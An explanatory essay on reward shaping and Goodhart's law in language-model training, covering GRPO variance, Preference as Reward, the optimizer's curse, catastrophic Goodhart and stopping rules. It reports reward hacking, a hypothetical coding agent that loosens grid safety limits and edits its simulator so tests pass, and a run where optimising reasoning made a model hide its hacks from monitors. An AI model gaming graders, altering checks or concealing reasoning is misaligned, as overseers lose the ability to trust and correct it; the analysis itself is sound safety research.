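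A group of answers that all get the same score may also do harm, because the penalty for moving away from the original model still applies. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by reward variance and found that the part of the update from the reward shrank as variance fell, while the part from the penalty and similar terms stayed about the same. They argue that when these terms dominate, a model drifts towards stock reasoning that looks varied but hardly depends on the question.

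### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to discard groups of answers that all got the same score and try more questions until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this as dynamic sampling. Adding it to a system that already had several other improvements raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 42 to 50.

Discarding groups means generating more answers. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, filtering gave the fastest learning but needed 3.5 times as many samples. Each simulated problem was only an adjustable probability of success, so the figure for a real language model could be quite different. The DAPO team argue that the extra sampling need not slow training much, since a few very long answers take up most of the sampling time.

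Filtering also tends to remove the hardest questions, which are often the ones the model most needs to learn, as *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that filtering held back accuracy after about 75 steps. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove the right answers to a question and leave only worse ones to compare. But the DAPO team describe dynamic sampling as removing whole groups of answers, so the cause of the result is unclear.

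A filter also cannot distinguish real differences from grader errors. If all eight answers are right but the grader wrongly rejects one, the group passes the filter even though its rewards differ only because of that error.

A developer can keep hard questions in training by sampling more answers to them, as *Reinforce-Ada* does, but this takes a lot of compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question the model answers correctly half the time needs 11 sampled answers to give 95% of the update that a very large group of answers would give, while one it answers correctly 5% of the time needs 69.

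Graded scores can separate answers that would all get 0 under pass/fail scoring. A program that passes two tests out of three can earn 2/3, even if no program in the group passes all three. But dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify tiny differences between scores. Suppose seven answers score 0.500 and one scores 0.501. After the division, the eighth answer gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38, the same as if it had scored 1 and they had scored 0. If the 0.001 difference is noise, training pushes the model strongly in a random direction.

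*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a case that scored each item by the share of 40 people who had named it. One person's vote could count as much as a unanimous vote. Training one model this way failed after about 850 steps, but another model trained without trouble once the researchers added a length control. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward was graded and noisy. It made little difference when the scores were reliable and all-or-nothing.

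A developer can also spread the scores further apart. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looks for new scores that maximize variance while keeping the same order, average and bounds. The solution gives the top answers the maximum score and the bottom ones the minimum, with at most one level in between.

For example, suppose eight equally likely answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.55, 0.45, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The new scores are 1 for the top four and 0 for the rest, which raises the variance from 0.066 to 0.25. Yang and colleagues report more efficient training, and suggest that the result helps explain why all-or-nothing rewards work well. But the new scores no longer distinguish among the top four answers. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation as usual, the push towards the best answer falls from +1.56 to +1, while the push towards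 the fourth-best rises from +0.20 to +1. The stretched scores therefore depend heavily on the comparison between 0.55 and 0.45, which a noisy reward model could easily get wrong.

### Preference as Reward

Large differences in score cause trouble too if the highest scores are unreliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose that a reward should have upper and lower bounds, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each answer with a reference answer that the original model wrote to the same prompt:

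V = sigmoid(score − reference score), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5. Raising its score by one point from there adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from four points above the reference to five adds only 0.011.

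Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, another small open model, for one epoch with several versions of the reward. They used PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's. The win rate below is the share of comparisons in which it preferred the trained model's answer, adjusted for length.

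| Reward | Win rate | Average length | Score on MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The model trained on raw scores learnt to write long, often incoherent answers full of phrases that the reward model scored highly. But the gap between 0.1% and 70.8% exaggerates the benefit of the S-shape. The penalty for moving away from the original model was only 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with raw scores. Min-max scaling, a straight line between the lowest and highest scores seen so far, did nearly as well as PAR after one epoch. PAR's advantage became clearer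 in a second epoch, when its win rate held up while min-max scaling's fell.

Clipping and the log-sigmoid reward, in the middle of the table, both fail. Clipping limits the reward, but the limits rise with the average score, so a model can probably keep earning more by inflating its scores. The log-sigmoid reward fails even though it flattens for high scores at the same rate as PAR, so flattening the top of the curve is not enough by itself. Unlike PAR, it has no lower bound, and it starts from a higher reference point.

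Fu and colleagues compared S-shaped functions of the raw score with the same functions centred on a reference answer, by subtracting the reference's score first. The centred versions consistently had higher win rates. Without centring, the answers to an easy prompt may all fall on the flat top of the curve, and the answers to a hard one may all fall on the flat bottom. A single reference answer worked about as well as ten. When the researchers used a steeper curve centred three points above the reference, the slope at the starting point was nearly 700 times smaller than PAR's. The model improved slowly at first and later began to exploit the reward.

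Fu and colleagues think PAR works partly by making rewards easier for the critic to predict. They prove that the variance of total reward is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. But at their setting of 0.999 this limit is one million, so the better evidence is that the critic's measured errors were smaller and steadier with PAR.

PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. With Llama3.1-8B, the final win rate was about 62% with PAR and 52% with raw scores. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, at 84% against 81%. Another reason PAR made less difference may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a group has only two answers, four and five points above the reference. PAR gives them 0.982 and 0.993, but the division turns these into −1 and +1, as it would with the raw scores, so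 PAR's flattening has no effect.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best model reached during training. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, so the developer does not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Comparison with coarse perception

PAR's curve resembles the S-shaped reward that Rayo and Becker derived for an agent that cannot perceive small differences, and the stretched scores of Yang and colleagues resemble Rayo and Becker's single step. This is only an analogy, as the problems differ in important ways, and neither Razin and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues make the connection.

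In both settings, a correct ranking is of little use if the rewards are too close together, and the designer should use a limited range of reward for the comparisons that matter. But with enough samples, a language model can still learn from a tiny difference in reward, so low variance usually leads to slow learning, not to random choice as it does for Rayo and Becker's agent.

Rayo and Becker's threshold separates the best action from others nearly as good, while reward variance measures differences among all the answers a model currently gives. The variance of an all-or-nothing reward is highest when half of those answers pass, so the threshold that maximizes it is the model's current median score. The two thresholds are the same only if the model already does as well as it can and the random variation in its scores is symmetrical.

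PAR gives little reward for differences among high scores because those differences are unreliable. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's preferences matched the judge's win rates only up to a preference of about 0.8, which corresponds to a score 1.4 points above the reference. Beyond that, a higher score was a poor guide to a better answer. In Rayo and Becker's model, higher output is always better, but the agent still gets little reward for differences among high outputs because the range of rewards is more useful at other output levels.

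This is also why PAR's reference should stay at the starting model, even though Rayo and Becker's threshold moves with what the agent can achieve. Once a model's answers score three points above the reference, another point adds only 0.03 to the reward. If the developer moved the reference up to the model's current level, another point would again add 0.23, but the model would also have a renewed incentive to exploit errors in the scores. Moving the reference makes sense if high scores remain reliable, as they may with a well-tested answer checker. With a reward model like the one Fu and colleagues used, leaving the reference fixed is safer.

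## Deciding how hard to optimise the measure

A language model that tries enough answers will find some that the grader overrates, whatever the shape of the reward. The developer therefore also has to decide how hard to optimise, for example how many answers to sample before picking the best, or how heavily to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Optimising harder finds better answers but also larger grading errors. Whether it helps achieve the goal depends on how large the errors can get and whether the answers with the largest errors are also bad.

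### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a school tests ten equally good teaching methods, and each result includes an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten results will overstate its method by 1.54 on average, because a method with a large positive error is more likely to have the highest result. With a thousand methods, the average overstatement grows to 3.24. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

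If the errors are random, the school can test the winner again and get an honest estimate. A fixed error will be the same the second time, so the school has to allow for it in advance. Statisticians do this by shrinkage, which means moving each measurement towards the average. Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the errors are independent and normal with variance v. Then

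E[G | M] = M / (1 + v)

An option measured at 3 with an error variance of 4 is worth 0.6 on average. One measured at 1.5 with an error variance of 0.25 is worth 1.2, so the school should choose the option with the lower score.

Shrinkage changes the choice only if some measurements are more reliable than others, but then it can matter a lot. Suppose 50 methods have an error variance of 0.25 and another 50 have an error variance of 4. The highest raw score nearly always belongs to a badly measured method, and the true value of the top-scoring method averages about 1.0. If the school picks the highest score after shrinkage, the average true value is about 2.0.

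Knowing v is difficult because a reward model usually gives a score without a margin of error. The model is probably least reliable on answers unlike those in its training data, and a hard search finds many of these.

If v is the same for every option, the highest score is still the best choice and a longer search always helps. With v = 1, the winner's true value averages 1.77 among 100 options and 2.72 among 10,000. In both cases the winner's score averages twice its true value, so the designer will be disappointed but still better off for having searched. This result depends on the errors being normal.

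### Weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suppose that the designer keeps only the highest-scoring options, and study the correlation between the measure and the goal among them. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, this correlation falls to about zero, so stricter selection is useless. In the strong form, it becomes negative, so stricter selection does harm.

Which form applies depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is set by the tail of the error distribution. The table applies their model to a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, with errors independent of the goal and an overall correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal. Each entry is the average value of the goal among the options kept. The chance that the power-law error exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/x³, much more slowly than for the other two.

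| Options kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Top one in a million | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

To see why, consider an option whose true value is g. It scores above m only if its error exceeds m − g. With exponential errors, the chance of this is

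e^(−λ(m − g)) = e^(−λm) × e^(λg)

where 1/λ is the average error. Once m is above 1, raising it further reduces the chance by the same factor for every option. Fewer options pass, but the mix of good and bad ones stays the same, so the average goal stops rising.

With the power-law error, the mix gets worse as m rises. At m = 2, the best options need an error of 1 and the worst need an error of 2, so the best are eight times as likely to pass. At m = 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the best are only 1.4 times as likely to pass. At high enough m, the selection is almost random with respect to the goal, but it never becomes worse than random because the errors are independent of the goal. With normal errors, the advantage of the best options keeps growing as m rises.

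El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from these results. If the overall correlation is ρ, it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than about

√(1/ρ² − 1)

If the smallest fraction that can safely be selected equals the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's, a correlation of 0.9 between the measure and the goal would allow selecting only about the top 49%, and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

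These figures are too pessimistic even for the cases they come from, because the paper uses 1 as the variance of a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, when it is 1/12. With the correct variance and exponential errors, further selection becomes useless once the designer keeps only the top 14% if the correlation is 0.9, or the top 4% if it is 0.99. In the power-law example above, the average value of the goal peaks when the designer keeps about the top 12%.

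The rule also needs a bounded goal and errors with an exponential or power-law tail. If the goal and the error are both normal, a correlation of 0.99 remains informative until the designer keeps only about one option in 50 billion, and the goal continues to rise even after that. If both have power-law tails, extreme scores usually come from whichever has the thicker tail, so the measure becomes more reliable among the top options when the goal's tail is thicker. A designer who knows only the overall correlation therefore can't tell how much selection is safe.

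### When bad options have larger errors

So far the errors have been as large for good options as for bad ones, but selection can do much more damage if bad options can have larger errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal. This happens because the error distribution has the thickest tails for the worst options, so those options get the most extreme scores.

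Their simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows a milder version. The designer chooses one setting of the algorithm to maximise users' satisfaction, but underestimates how far people's tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The setting with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best setting scored 56,539.

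Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They first let the goal and the error be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m,

E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

As long as the goal varies more than the error, this grows with m. They call the result benign because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the measure among the top options goes to zero. If the error varies more than the goal, a + c can be negative, in which case selection lowers the average goal. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, each extra point of threshold lowers it by a quarter of a point. The designer could discover this problem from an ordinary sample before selecting anything, because a + c is the covariance between the measure and the goal over all options.

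In their second case, the error has a power-law tail and is largest for the worst options, and the average goal falls to its minimum as the score threshold rises. It falls faster when the tail is lighter. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², options that score above 100 have an average goal of about 0.0001, compared with 1 for all options. If the chance is 1/x⁴, the average is about 0.00000001. But scores above 100 are also rarer with the lighter tail, by the same factor. When selection is very strict, the average goal roughly equals the fraction of options kept with either tail. A designer who keeps one option in a million will do about equally badly with both, so the finding is no reason to prefer heavy-tailed errors.

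### Penalising movement away from the original model

The penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour is usually β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

where Q(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y and P(y) is the probability that the trained model does. A model that always gave an answer it had originally given once in a thousand attempts would have a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9. The best policy under the penalty makes each answer more likely in proportion to e^(M/β).

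*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty works for some errors and can fail for others. Suppose the goal and the error are independent and normal, with variances 1 and v. Training then raises the average goal by 1/β and the average error by v/β. Part of the shift is wasted on error, but weakening the penalty always raises the average goal. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for any independent, light-tailed error, as long as the goal has no upper limit. An error is light-tailed if large values become rare at least as fast as in some exponential distribution.

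Now suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. The original model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion attempts. If training raises this to once in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1.5, and the KL divergence is only 0.013. If training instead makes errors above a million appear once in a million attempts, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003. The average reward can therefore rise without limit for almost no KL penalty, while nearly all of the model's answers stay the same. Its average performance on the goal may not improve, and Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

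The trick doesn't work when the errors have light tails. If they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, giving an answer with an error above 10 one time in ten raises the average error by about 1 and has a KL divergence of about 5. Shifting the whole distribution up by 1 raises the average by about as much, with a KL divergence of 0.5.

These proofs show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A model cannot learn from an answer it never produces, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion is unlikely to turn up in an ordinary training run. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds, and point out that a bounded reward, such as the S-shaped one in the previous section, prevents the problem. But bounds can do harm when the goal itself has heavy tails. If the designer of a share-trading program capped the penalty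 for losses, the program would be penalised no more for a very large loss than for one that just reached the cap.

To see which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models, Starling, with 7 billion parameters, and a smaller one with 1.4 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for random strings of words and symbols. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for high-scoring text, but the best they found scored only about 2.2. The original language model was so unlikely to write this text that giving it as 1% of answers would mean a KL divergence of 13 from that model, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

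This is fairly good evidence that those two reward models were not vulnerable to catastrophic Goodhart, although a better search might have found worse errors. It provides little evidence about other graders. In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed measuring tails in real applications as future work.

### Why performance can still fall

If errors in reward models are light-tailed, the theory suggests that more training should keep helping, but experiments had already found otherwise. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised language models against reward models that had learnt from a "gold" reward, which stood in for human judgment. The gold reward rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of several answers, it followed the formula

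gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Independent normal errors would give a straight line, with b equal to zero. The decline was smaller with larger reward models and with more training data.

Kwa and colleagues think the explanation is that the error depends on the goal, and they give an example in which light tails are not enough. Suppose the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The measure has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for options whose true value is between −1 and 1, and is exact for all others. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so extreme selection finds options worth no more than 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the better of the mediocre options need smaller errors to score very high.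 The error averages zero at every level of the goal, so a check for bias would not detect the problem.

Performance can also fall without any noise, if raising the measure uses up something the goal needs. For the teacher in an earlier section, an hour of explaining adds one point to the score and one unit of learning, while an hour of drilling adds two points and no learning. Suppose the teacher has nine hours, starts with an empty timetable, and always changes it in whatever direction raises the score fastest. The teacher first adds two hours of drilling for each hour of explaining, until the timetable is full with three hours of explaining and six of drilling. After that, the score can rise only if drilling replaces explaining. Replacing all three hours of explaining raises the score from 15 to 18 and reduces learning from 3 to 0.

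*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) shows that the same geometry applies to reinforcement learning in general. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the goal each increase at a constant rate in a fixed direction across it. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, the goal rises too, at least until training reaches a face of the solid and has to turn. Each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction, and the goal may start to fall after one of them.

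They tested this in small simulated worlds, using proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it does not predict how often real training will go wrong. The results show that the true reward can decline without an unusual error distribution, and that many imperfect proxies cause no decline.

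The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, training should stop when

gain in proxy per unit of movement < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

In the teacher's case, the angle is 63 degrees and the steepest possible gain is 2.24 points per unit of movement, so the threshold is 2. The teacher gains 2.24 points per unit in the first stage but only 0.71 in the second, and so stops under the rule as soon as the timetable is full. Learning stays at 3, although the ideal timetable would have produced 9.

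In the simulations, the rule prevented every decline, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses this much because it guards against a decline in every goal within the angle θ, even though most of those goals would have continued to rise. It also fails if the designer's estimate of θ is too small. Stopping early is therefore most attractive where a decline would be much worse than a missed gain.

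Skalse and colleagues' result on hackable rewards, described at the start, shows why a designer can rarely find a perfectly safe proxy. The designer therefore has to decide how far to optimise nearly any practical proxy.

### How much a capable agent needs to know

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask when a very capable agent with an imperfect reward would cause a disaster. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do this, because nobody would accept its code.

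In their model the agent knows its environment perfectly and chooses whatever maximises a fixed reward for outcomes. They compare two uninformed baselines. An agent that acts without any knowledge is useless but harmless. An agent that skilfully maximises a reward unrelated to what people want is likely to rearrange the world in a way that people would hate. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold t, which lies between the two baselines. They prove that an agent can stay above the threshold only if its reward contains at least this much information about the true reward:

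bits ≥ (1/p) × [t × log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

Here b is roughly the value of maximising an unrelated reward. To define p, we consider the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The highest such average for any outcome is p. If p is small, the reward has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes, as a list of fallbacks, because the agent probably couldn't bring about any given one.

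For example, let t be 0.5 and b be 0.01. The expression in square brackets is then 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot for a person to write down, but a reward model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. The bound alone therefore doesn't rule out such a model, but the comparison doesn't show that the model is safe, because only some of those 14 gigabytes concern what people want.

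Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure, millions or billions of terabytes. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, since an outcome in their example is a record of everything the coding agent will observe. But the formula counts only the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, and that takes far fewer bits if many outcomes are safe. With t at 0.5, the expression in square brackets comes to a terabyte only if b is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. They could reply that almost every conceivable record is meaningless noise, so safe outcomes are that rare. The conclusion then depends on whether a capable agent with the wrong reward would produce something like noise or something closer to the ordinary world.

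The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the others. This is false for electricity grids, where two years without a blackout are about equally good even if the sensor readings differ, so Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value. Grouping can help more than they argue, because a group can include a different outcome for each environment, whereas they expect similar outcomes to be possible in the same environments. Any particular record of sensor readings is unlikely to be possible in a given environment, but "no blackout and no change to the safety limits" may be possible in almost every environment. If so, p for that group is close to 1, and the bound falls to a few bits.

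A low bound does not mean a few bits are enough. The paper makes a good case that a fixed reward for outcomes becomes more dangerous as the agent gets better at achieving them. It does not support its claim that the results apply to every objective AI companies now produce, since the proof requires rewards that don't generalise and an agent that fully maximises its reward. Developers can also change a reward when they see it going wrong, as long as the agent lets them.

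### Why some pressure is better than none

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They give the agent a limited ability to optimise, by making it maximise

λ × (proxy reward) − KL

where λ is the optimisation pressure and the KL divergence is from an uninformed starting policy. This is the same penalty as before, with λ = 1/β. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is some proxy and some positive λ that together do better than no optimisation, provided that some of the starting policies are better than others.

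When λ is small, average performance on the goal changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the measure and the goal among the agent's original behaviours, so any measure that correlates positively with the goal helps at first. Suppose half of a model's original answers are poor, 49.9% are good, and 0.1% contain a trick that fools the grader. The three kinds score 0, 1 and 2 on the measure, but their true values are 0, 1 and −10.

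| Pressure λ | Average measure | Average goal | Answers with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 3.7% |
| 4 | 1.08 | −0.08 | 9.7% |

The measure keeps rising as pressure increases, but the goal peaks at a pressure of just under 2. As with the strength of a straight-line reward, moderate pressure gives most of the benefit, and twice the best pressure leaves the designer worse off than doing nothing. The peak's location does not follow from the theorem. In this example it depends on how common and how harmful the trick is, and a developer who had noticed the trick would fix the grader instead.

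Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation set on principle, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They add that under strong optimisation, unlimited decline in the true goal is plausibly the default. The first point is reasonable for a system whose failure would be irreversible, but where failures are reversible, a developer can increase the pressure gradually and look for signs of trouble. The second is harder to support, because the proofs they rely on need heavy tails or a particular link between error and goal, and the limited tests of reward models have found mostly light tails.

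### Signs that the measure and the goal have separated

The measure gives little warning that the goal has peaked, since it rises both before and after the peak. Checking a sample with a more reliable grader, as advised earlier, is most useful here if the sample includes the highest-scoring options. Some drop in the correlation between measure and goal is expected among those options. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the overall correlation between measure and goal is ρ = 0.9, as in the earlier table, the correlation within the top 1% is only 0.54, even though selection is still working well. The warning sign is that the top 1% are worse on the goal than the options just below them.

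The scores can also show whether the tail is heavy. With normal scores, the best of a million options is typically about 1.5 times as far above the average as the best of a thousand. With the power-law error used above, the ratio is about ten. If a search suddenly turns up scores far beyond any seen before, they are more likely to come from measurement error than from exceptionally good answers, unless the goal has a heavy tail too.

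Any such check has to stay out of the reward. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run that had directly optimised a model's written reasoning, which developers read to find out whether a model is exploiting its grader.

During the run, features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Anyone who relied on those terms would have concluded that the model was hacking much less. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If total hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80.

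In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the direct pressure caused the fall in the first run. That run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. Google identified hacks by features of the solutions. These features are also a proxy, but a model could not hide them by changing only what it wrote in its reasoning.
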